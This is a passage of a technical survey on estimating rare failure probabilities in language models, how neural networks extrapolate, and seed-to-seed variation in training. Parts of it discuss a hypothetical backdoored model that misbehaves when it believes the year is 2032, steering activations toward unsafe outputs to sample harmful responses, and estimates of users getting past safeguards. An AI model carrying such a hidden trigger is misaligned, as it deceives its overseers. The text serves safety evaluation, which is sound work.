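Importance sampling gave the best estimates at every model size. ITGIS was best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton also measured errors on a logarithmic scale. On the four-layer model, a typical MHIS estimate was wrong by a factor of about 5, which is still a large error but smaller than the factors of 9 for QLD and 14 for the constant guess.

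Hilton concluded that methods based on searching for inputs were performing best, but ARC prefers methods that need no example of the failure. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. Treating the hash as random gives the right answer, about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

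The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c separately for each method and input source to minimise the loss. They scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens, so its own true probability did not affect its adjusted estimate. But the fit still used the true probabilities of those other tokens. If every estimate from some method were 100 times too low, this step would remove the error. The table therefore shows how accurate the methods can be after calibration against true probabilities, which are not available when estimating a truly unknown probability.

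### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the same methods without calibration and added a new one based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, called levels. A sample must pass every lower level to reach the top one, so the probability of the event is the product of the probabilities of passing each level from the one before. For example, if there are five levels and each such probability is one in ten, the event has probability 10⁻⁵.

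The simplest version draws 2,000 samples, scores how close each comes to the event, and keeps the best 200. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, then moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes a sample below the lowest score among the 200 it kept. After five rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁵. Under ideal conditions, the estimate's typical error is about 15%, and the method uses 10,000 scored samples plus the computation needed to move them. Plain sampling would need about 4.4 million samples to reach the same error.

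Text is awkward for this purpose because it can't change by small amounts. Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), instead changes the activations near the end of the model and scores each sample by the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit. It keeps the top 40% of 2,000 samples at each level, so an event with probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. Between levels, it makes 900 small random changes to each sample, with a slight pull towards typical activations.

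The method needs a prior, a distribution that describes which activations are typical. To build it, Parulekar and Liu whiten 65,536 recorded activations and model each coordinate with a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped but gives extreme values more probability than a Gaussian does. GA-AMLS then estimates how often an activation drawn from the prior would produce the target token. This frequency equals the probability they want only if the prior is accurate far out in the tails, where they have recorded few or no activations.

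The choice of prior can greatly change the estimates. Parulekar and Liu tried several priors on the two-layer model with 12 target tokens from the hexadecimal source. With a Gaussian prior, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. That number fell to one with the Student-t prior they normally use, and to zero with an even heavier-tailed prior. On two other sources, the choice made little difference.

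The normal prior also treats the whitened coordinates as independent, so GA-AMLS makes an assumption much like QLD's. A prior that lets several coordinates take extreme values at the same time removed the one remaining failure in this small test. Even with a perfect fit, some of the activations that the sampler reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

### Scores that reverse the ranking

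To score estimates of zero, Parulekar and Liu introduce the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability P and an estimate Q, the loss is

P^(α−2) ∫ (u − P)(u + ε)^(−α) du,

with u running from P to Q. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when Q is zero. The factor in front makes a given relative error cost about the same whether P is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The exponent α sets the relative cost of estimates that are too low and too high. When ε is zero, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 treats the two directions equally.

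The difference is greatest for large errors. With α = 1.5 and a negligible ε, the loss is about 59 whether an estimate is a thousand times too high or a thousand times too low. With α = 2, the loss is about 6 for the high estimate and about 992 for the low one. This difference changes which method has the lowest average loss.

| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
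|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,020 | 857 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

When the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, GA-AMLS clearly outperforms QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models. The two are nearly tied on the two-layer model, where GA-AMLS does better on six of the eight sources but very badly on the hexadecimal one. When the loss penalizes underestimates more, QLD does better at every model size because it tends to estimate too high, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth overall but occasionally estimates far too low.

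Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer QLD, since missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. But QLD has this advantage only because it happens to overestimate on these models, and its independence assumption can just as easily make an estimate too low. A GA-AMLS user could deliberately multiply each estimate by a safety factor, though a factor of ten would not correct an estimate that is a thousand times too low.

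Importance sampling falls from first place to last because it so often returns zero. With α = 1.5 and the ε used for the table, an estimate of zero for a probability of 10⁻⁷ receives a penalty of about 334. A larger ε would reduce this penalty, so the gap between importance sampling and the other methods depends partly on the choice of ε. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results. The two rankings are still compatible, because importance sampling is the most informative method after calibration even though its raw output is the least reliable.

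The ground truth is uncertain for the rarest tokens. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs about four times in 2³² runs, so the measured probability is typically off by about half. When Parulekar and Liu excluded tokens with fewer than 20 occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD at every size, even with α = 1.5. GA-AMLS does best on rare events, while QLD had the lower loss on the two-layer and four-layer models for tokens more common than about 5 in 10 million.

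The methods also used very different amounts of computation. On the two-layer model, one GA-AMLS estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. A GA-AMLS estimate uses as many arithmetic operations as about 7.6 million ordinary runs of the model. Plain sampling with that many runs would produce a 10⁻⁵ event about 76 times, but would almost always miss a 10⁻⁹ event. For the more common targets in this benchmark, GA-AMLS therefore has no clear advantage over running the model more often.

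### Longer responses and larger models

A single token is a very limited kind of failure. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer who feared one particular token could just block it. Dangerous behaviour is more likely to involve a long response or a series of actions. Several groups extended these methods to whole responses from larger models in 2026, but most of them fix the query and estimate its elicitation probability, the probability that the model produces a specified behaviour in one sampled response. The randomness then comes from the model's choice of words rather than from the input.

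Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to this problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They create an unsafe version of a model by shifting its activations in a direction that separates safe from unsafe examples. They sample responses from the unsafe version, have another model judge which are harmful, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

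These weights can become extreme because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If each of 100 tokens is 10% more likely under the unsafe version, the response gets a weight of about 1/14,000. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the two models' predictions, or by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens.

They tested five models with up to 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Estimates from 1,000 responses by the unsafe version mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses.

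This check works only down to probabilities of about 10⁻⁴, and Angell and colleagues left out requests with no harmful response among the 10,000. They also report much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4, which nobody has compared with a ground truth. If an unsafe version misses some of the ways the original model can fail, the estimate would be too low, as in the example with two pairs of words.

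*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting that needs no unsafe version of the model. The method generates many responses at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones. It then makes more copies of responses in sparse groups and fewer in crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. If a group with a weight of 1/1,000 grows to 100 copies, each counts as 1/100,000. The estimates are right on average for any grouping, but a good grouping makes them much less variable. Early in a response, grouping by the model's activations worked better than grouping by a toxicity score, because a story's first few words rarely show how it will develop.

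The improvement so far is modest. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, toxic continuations of one opening had a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The best version of the method was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but its estimates still varied from run to run by more than the probability itself. When Liu and colleagues ran Angell and colleagues' method on the same task, its estimates varied more than those of plain sampling would have.

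On Llama-3.1-8B, the new method's estimates came within 14% to 26% of the reference values, closer than the alternatives. However, the events had probabilities between 0.25% and 4%, so they were not very rare. For an event with a probability of 2.6%, for example, plain sampling with the same number of responses (1,024) would have found about 27 cases.

Splitting also helps when people change their definition of failure. Liu and colleagues relaxed the definition of a toxic story and reused their existing responses. Their best estimates stayed within about 2% of the reference value, whereas reusing the responses from Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low. That method had concentrated on the old definition and produced too few of the newly included stories.

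Two other papers use the same product of conditional probabilities without holding the query fixed. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies it to pairs of prompts and responses from models whose weights are unavailable. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how likely a population of users is to get past a model's safeguards, and notes that Wu and Hilton's importance sampling must be retuned for each behaviour.

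### Choosing the input distribution

All these methods estimate a probability for inputs or queries that somebody has specified, and a small change to a query can change the probability greatly. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance for the most harmful of 25 ordinary paraphrases. An accurate estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to the probability for another. A later section discusses forecasts for queries that nobody has tested.

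Hilton suggests choosing a broad distribution. To test the model that misbehaves when it believes the year is 2032, one could generate newspaper articles with randomly chosen presidents and other details. Nobody knows which details would trigger the misbehaviour, but some rare combination might, and the estimator would then have to detect a tiny probability of failure. Wu and Hilton add that failure must be defined strictly enough that the model could not meet the definition by accident, since a broad distribution will include many strange inputs.

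This avoids writing a convincing input by hand, but the random details must still include the convincing ones. Researchers would also have to go beyond the benchmark's independent tokens to use such a distribution. Nobody has yet tested any of these methods against a known hidden trigger of this kind.

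## How networks behave on inputs far from their training data

The methods described so far estimate an average or a probability over a specified source of inputs. Sometimes people instead want to know a network's output for one particular input outside the training range, such as the braking distance it will predict for a car travelling twice as fast as any in its training data. Theory and experiment give partial answers, because a network's architecture limits the form of its output even where there are no training examples.

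### Straight lines outside the training range

In a network with one input x and one hidden layer of ReLU units, each unit computes max(0, wx + b), which is zero on one side of x = −b/w and a sloping line on the other. The output is a weighted sum of these units plus a constant, so its graph consists of straight pieces that meet at those points. With 64 hidden units, the graph has at most 64 corners, and beyond the outermost corner on each side it is a single straight line.

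A ReLU network's output eventually changes at a constant rate along any straight line outward from the origin. The network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A straight path that leaves a convex region never returns to it. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that every such path eventually enters a region and stays there.

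The proof doesn't establish how far away that final region begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output usually becomes linear close to the training data. They trained ReLU MLPs on nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The paper also proves that, for two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps, the slope at distance t along a given direction differs from its final value by at most a constant times 1/t.

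Suppose a network learns x² from examples between −1 and 1. If it continues along the tangent at 1, which is 2x − 1, it predicts 19 at x = 10, where the true value is 100, and 199 at x = 100, where the true value is 10,000. Real networks only approximate the tangent. If the last straight piece of the network's output runs from x = 0.8 to x = 1, its slope is 1.8 and the prediction at x = 10 is about 17. In both cases, someone who knows the function and the training range can predict the network's wrong answer fairly well without running it.

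A ReLU MLP's straight-line extrapolation is correct only if the true function is also straight in that direction. Xu and colleagues found that these networks extrapolated linear functions well but failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. Their theorem for linear functions requires training data in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, or allowed only negative values for some inputs, the errors outside the training range were much larger.

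The shape of a network's predictions far from its training data depends on its activation function. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3. With sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, the predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, gave nearly straight lines on both sides. At x = 200 and x = −200, the GELU network returned about 1,100 and 1,180, but the true value is 40,000. Rocha and colleagues also estimated the two slopes from the trained network's weights by adding up products of those weights. The estimates matched the measured slopes, although a network with one input is a very easy case.

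Many modern networks, including transformers, also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Once an input is very large, doubling it roughly doubles both the values and their standard deviation, so the normalised values barely change. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved that in infinitely wide networks, a single layer normalisation step keeps the expected output within a finite bound for every input. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit.

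When Ziomek and colleagues tested ordinary networks, the ones without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while the normalised ones soon levelled off. The researchers also trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins and tested them on proteins larger than any in training. The normalised networks explained about 50% of the variance, compared with 31% for the standard network, although the two did about equally well on small proteins. But levelling off is wrong when the true function keeps rising, as it did in one of their toy problems.

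### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If f₁, …, f_K are the scores, the probability of class k is

exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. In a ReLU network, each score eventually changes linearly as the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction. Scores with different slopes then grow further apart, so the class whose score has the largest slope ends up with a probability close to 1. For example, if there are two classes and multiplying an input by α makes the difference between their scores 0.5α, the probability of the leading class rises from 62% at α = 1 to 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20, even though scaling the input adds no evidence for that class.

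Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction, provided no two classes have exactly the same slopes in the outer regions. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only delays the effect. To test the theorem, they took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until a classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

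Pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the origin and the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Hein and colleagues measured a milder effect on ordinary images. The photograph classifier's average confidence was 95% on its own test images, 80% on house numbers and 74% on classrooms. The digit classifier's was 99% on digits, 65% on clothing and 46% on noise. Confidence was too high on images that belonged to none of the classes, but it fell as the images became less familiar.

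### Reversion to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that this fall is part of a general pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions often move towards the best constant guess, the single answer that minimises the training loss when the inputs are ignored. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data. If 70% of the training photographs show cats and 30% show dogs, the best constant guess is 70% cat and 30% dog. For a network trained to minimise squared error, it is the average of the training answers.

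They tested the idea on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. The shifts included noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects, skin images from other countries and product reviews by new users. They measured each shift by training a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs, then averaging the probability it gave that the new inputs were new. A value of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. They then measured how far the original network's predictions were from the best constant guess. The predictions generally moved closer to that guess as the shift grew, for three different loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

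The evidence is weaker for text than for images. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could bring predictions closer to the constant even without a shift.

Kang and colleagues' explanation concerns the later layers, each of which computes Wφ + b, where φ is the list of values from the previous layer, W is a weight matrix and b is a list of constants called biases. Training makes W respond mainly to the few directions in which φ varies on the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produce a φ that lies partly outside those directions, so Wφ is smaller than it is on training inputs. This shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues measured the shrinkage on rotated digits and noisy photographs.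 When they set the values in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant guess. They also proved parts of the explanation for simplified ReLU networks.

They also report exceptions. Adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to mislead the network, produced larger internal values than ordinary digits and moved predictions away from the constant. A network that estimates age from faces reverted to the constant when the photographs were blurred, but not when they contained impulse noise (scattered corrupted pixels). Its age estimates rose as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

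Reverting to a constant prediction makes a system cautious only if that constant is a cautious answer. In one experiment, a correct label scored 1 point, a wrong label scored −4 and declining to answer scored 0. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. A network trained to predict these scores therefore reverted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining, and it declined more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, because it was not trained with that option.

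### Which shifts favour which pattern

Both patterns can occur in the same network because its scores are given by Wφ + b. If a shift makes Wφ larger, the differences between the scores grow and the network becomes more confident. If a shift makes Wφ smaller, the scores move toward the biases b. A large shift, however it is measured from outside the network, can therefore have either effect.

| Shift | Usual effect on the output | Evidence |
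|---|---|---|
| Larger numerical inputs, no normalisation | Continues in a nearly straight line (ReLU or GELU) | Xu and colleagues; Rocha and colleagues |
| Larger numerical inputs, with layer normalisation | Levels off | Ziomek and colleagues |
| Pixel values multiplied beyond their normal range | Confidence approaches 100% | Hein and colleagues |
| Blur, rotation, sketches or unfamiliar styles | Moves towards the best constant guess | Kang and colleagues |
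| Changes that strengthen a learned feature | Moves away from the constant | Kang and colleagues |

These are tendencies, and the details can vary between training runs, as a later section describes. For example, in one of Rocha and colleagues' 15 GELU networks, every hidden unit had a positive input weight, so the network's output grew for large positive inputs but approached a constant for large negative ones.

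### Transformers and language models

The meaning of "far away" is less clear for a language model. Its inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they can't be made a thousand times larger than usual. Unfamiliar text combines familiar tokens in new ways or concerns things the model never learned.

Small transformers that process numbers allow a more direct comparison with the earlier work, and they don't necessarily extrapolate linearly even when trained only on straight lines. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes transformers that receive example points from a straight line and must predict another point on it. The models were accurate for x between 0 and 1, the range used in training, but their predictions failed abruptly outside it, even though the function was still a straight line. Accuracy fell sharply even for x between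 −1 and 0, where the inputs are no larger in magnitude than in training.

There is evidence that language models show a modified form of reversion. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). They suggest that when the model lacks the knowledge to answer some of these examples, it can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. It should then give the same kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

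Changing only the unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data changed how a language model answered unfamiliar questions. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to familiar examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while half of those to unfamiliar examples were B and half were C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the fine-tuned model's predictions came to 50% B and 50% C. Another experiment replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that answer to new questions it was unlikely to know. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were instead spread randomly over the training examples, the model's use of the phrase no longer depended on how unfamiliar a question was.

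The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards. The model gained 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. When it also lost 3 points for declining to answer, it guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a random guess among four options loses 1.75 points on average. When there was no penalty for declining, it declined to answer those questions.

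These controlled changes are stronger evidence of a cause than the correlations in the image study. But the questions were all in the same style as the fine-tuning examples and had short answers. The experiments show what a model does when it lacks a fact, but not how it would respond to an unfamiliar kind of situation.

### Error under a known shift

Kernel theory can predict the average size of the error, as well as its general form, if the change in the inputs is known exactly. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. For a neural network, the relevant kernel measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output for x. In certain infinitely wide networks, this kernel stays fixed throughout training, and the trained network makes the same predictions as kernel regression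 with that kernel.

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the error of kernel regression when the test inputs come from a different source. They split the true function into components, each with a strength η that depends on the kernel and the training distribution. After training on P examples, the average prediction contains a fraction

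Pη / (Pη + κ)

of each component, where κ is a number calculated from the kernel and the amount of data. If P = 100 and κ = 1, the network has learned 91% of a component with η = 0.1 but only 9% of one with η = 0.001. The error under a shift depends on how prominent the poorly learned components are in the new inputs. The formula describes this with an overlap matrix, whose entries are averages of products of components over the new source.

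For example, suppose the true function is x₁ + 0.5x₂ and x₂ was always 0 in training. The data give no information about the effect of x₂, so kernel regression with a linear kernel gives it zero weight. If x₂ has mean 0 and standard deviation s in the new source, the resulting mean squared error is 0.25s², which is 0.25 when s = 1 and 25 when s = 10, regardless of the number of training examples. A shift can also reduce the error if it makes the well-learned components more prominent.

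Canatar and colleagues checked the formula on 1,000 images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They used it to find two ways of changing how often each image appeared, one that should lower the test error and one that should raise it. The measured errors of ReLU networks with 2,000 units per layer closely matched the predictions in both cases. However, the shift changed only the frequencies of the same 1,000 images, and the calculation used the correct labels of all of them, so the experiment did not test the formula on a new kind of image.

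The formula's central assumption is that the kernel stays fixed, but networks usually learn new internal features during training, which changes the kernel. The derivation also approximates certain quantities as Gaussian and uses a method from physics that isn't fully rigorous. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) refines related error formulas but leaves feature learning as an open problem. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports that a trained digit classifier was more accurate on inputs that were more similar to the training data, as measured by the network's own kernel. Accuracy was poor on printed digits after training on handwritten ones. Such a similarity score may help to identify risky inputs, but its correlation with accuracy isn't enough to predict the network's answers.

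In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived a comparable formula for a simplified transformer that estimates a linear relationship from examples in its input. The formula gives the model's error when the relationships in testing follow a different distribution from those in training. It agreed with simulations and showed that a greater variety of training tasks can increase the error if the test tasks are poorly matched to them. A measure of mismatch taken from the formula also predicted the performance of more realistic transformers, but only ones trained on the same regression problem. Nobody can yet write down the distribution of tasks that a general language model is given, so the formula cannot be applied to one.

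### Predicting the output for one new input

The kind of network determines what a practitioner can predict for a single new input. If the network takes numerical inputs and has no normalisation, the practitioner can run it at several points beyond the training range, in the direction of the expected change. If the outputs lie on a straight line, extending the line gives a reasonable forecast. If the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, the practitioner can use the weights to calculate the last point where the slope changes, and the forecast is exact beyond that point.

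For an image classifier, the best constant guess is easy to calculate from the training labels. It is harder to find out whether the expected shift makes the network revert to that guess. This requires running the network on sample images with the same kind of change, such as blur or a new camera, and measuring whether the values in the late layers shrink. The age estimator shows why results for one kind of image damage can't replace a test of another. Even if the network reverts, this gives only a rough forecast for one image. Falling confidence is more useful for predicting average accuracy, which a later section covers.

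For a fine-tuned language model, one can expect answers to unfamiliar questions to resemble the answers given in the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by how badly the model did before fine-tuning, which requires knowing the correct answers. To judge whether a new question is unfamiliar, a practitioner would therefore need a set of questions on the same subject with known answers.

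Predicting whether the output will be correct also requires knowledge of the true function. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives the example of sin(x) and a degree-9 polynomial that approximates it. Between −π and π the two differ by at most about 0.007, so noisy data from that range may not distinguish them. At 3π, however, sin(x) is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. If the modeller knows that the function repeats and gives the network sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x, every new point matches one in the training range.

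Scientists and engineers sometimes know something about the true function that a network approximates. *Into the danger zone* (2026) notes that networks in scientific computing often remain accurate much further from their training data than pessimistic guarantees imply, and raises the question of which assumptions about the true function would make this possible.

Hidden triggers are hardest to predict with these methods. Hilton's hypothetical model that misbehaves in 2032 would need an internal feature that responds strongly to evidence of the date. The trigger would then make the internal values larger, as did the noise that the age estimator treated as wrinkles, so there would be no reason to expect the model's output to revert to a harmless constant.

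## Repeated training runs that agree in training and differ on new inputs

A network's behaviour on new inputs depends partly on chance, because its starting weights and the order of its training examples are random. A number called the random seed determines both, so researchers can change only the seed, train again and see which answers change.

### Equal scores, different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on the same dataset, MNLI, to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT, and the runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier. On MNLI examples not used in training, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

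The researchers then used HANS, a test designed to catch shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", since neither implies the other. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the runs, where guessing would give 50%.

The runs' scores were fairly consistent on five of HANS's six main categories but ranged from 5% to 55% on the sixth, where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. The runs differed mainly in how much they relied on this shortcut. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the runs that relied on the shortcut and the runs that did better lie in separate low-error regions of weight space. The next section covers attention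 patterns that predict which rule a run learned.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These networks may still behave differently on data from other sources. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 50 different random seeds. They tested the resulting networks on damaged copies of the photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

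| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The runs varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A run's score on ordinary images gave little indication of its score on damaged ones. Similarly, two copies of a network that looks for eye disease in retinal photographs had nearly identical calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) on the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth.

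Repeated training can't reveal a fault that every run shares. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so training would favour using them in every run. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that they are right. All 100 runs in McCoy and colleagues' study were wrong on the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test examples, although some of those examples are arguably mislabelled.

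Disagreement between runs can also mislead, because part of the spread in their scores is sampling error from a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this error from real differences by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of its accuracy over the whole distribution the test set was drawn from was only 0.21 points. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation came from real differences between runs. A range from 0% to 66% is too wide to be explained by the test set's limited size alone.

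### Language models since 2025

Recent studies have repeated pretraining as well as fine-tuning. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds for each size. Training mostly went the same way across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that such runs give to each next token. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ. Early in training the runs became more alike, then they diverged, and later they slowly became more alike again. This last stage was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. The runs agreed more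 reliably on common words than on rare ones.

*Find Central Dogma Again* (2025) suggests that the spread between runs grows with the distance from the training data. Its models learned a task in English, then attempted it in other languages and on pairs of DNA and protein sequences. Apart from one outlier, accuracy on French and Chinese varied by no more than 8 percentage points between seeds. Accuracy on the DNA and protein pairs varied by more than 20 points, and most runs did only slightly better than guessing.

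Yang and Park (2026) report the largest of these experiments in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small transformers, differing only in their seeds, on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never received the cities' coordinates, so they had to build their own internal map. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

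The models' pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, and after fine-tuning their median accuracy on unmixed questions was 89%. On mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Pretraining loss barely helped to identify those 15, since the 27 models with the lowest loss included two of them, about as many as 27 models chosen at random would. A simple test of the pretrained models' internal values did better. The tenth of models that scored highest on it included seven of the 15.

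Yang and Park also found a cause of these differences in the models' internal values. In a separate version of the experiment, adding each city's true coordinates to the model's internal values raised average accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while adding shuffled coordinates had no effect. They then trained two poorly performing models to match a good model's internal values, which raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. Training them to match the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%, even though the outputs became more alike. Matching internal values also helped weak runs of two real language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but only when the values came from the deeper layers.

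These experiments estimate how often a training procedure produces a given behaviour, and they can miss uncommon behaviours. If 5.4% of runs generalise well, as in Yang and Park's experiment, there is a 57% chance that none of ten runs will. Few developers could afford even ten full training runs of a large language model. For a network that already exists, other runs can show which of its answers are in doubt, but not what those answers will be.

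### The share of weight space

Instead of training many times, one could try to calculate which functions training is likely to find. One proposal is that training tends to find the functions computed by the largest share of possible weight settings. Suppose a network with random weights has a 1 in a billion chance of following the shape rule for waterbirds and a 3 in a billion chance of following the background rule. If no other rule fits the training photographs, the proposal predicts that a quarter of training runs will learn the shape rule and three-quarters will learn the background rule.

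Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this idea. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training method. Let P(f) be the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f, and let P(S) be the probability that they fit the whole training set S. For a function that fits S, the predicted probability is

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

and it is zero for any other function. The researchers compared this with P_SGD(f | S), the share of actual training runs that end at f.

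Their main test used a network with two hidden layers, trained on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same answers on 100 test images. This leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions that fit the training set. They trained the network a million times to measure P_SGD. Random weights almost never fit 10,000 images, so they calculated P_B with a formula for infinitely wide networks and drew a million samples from that.

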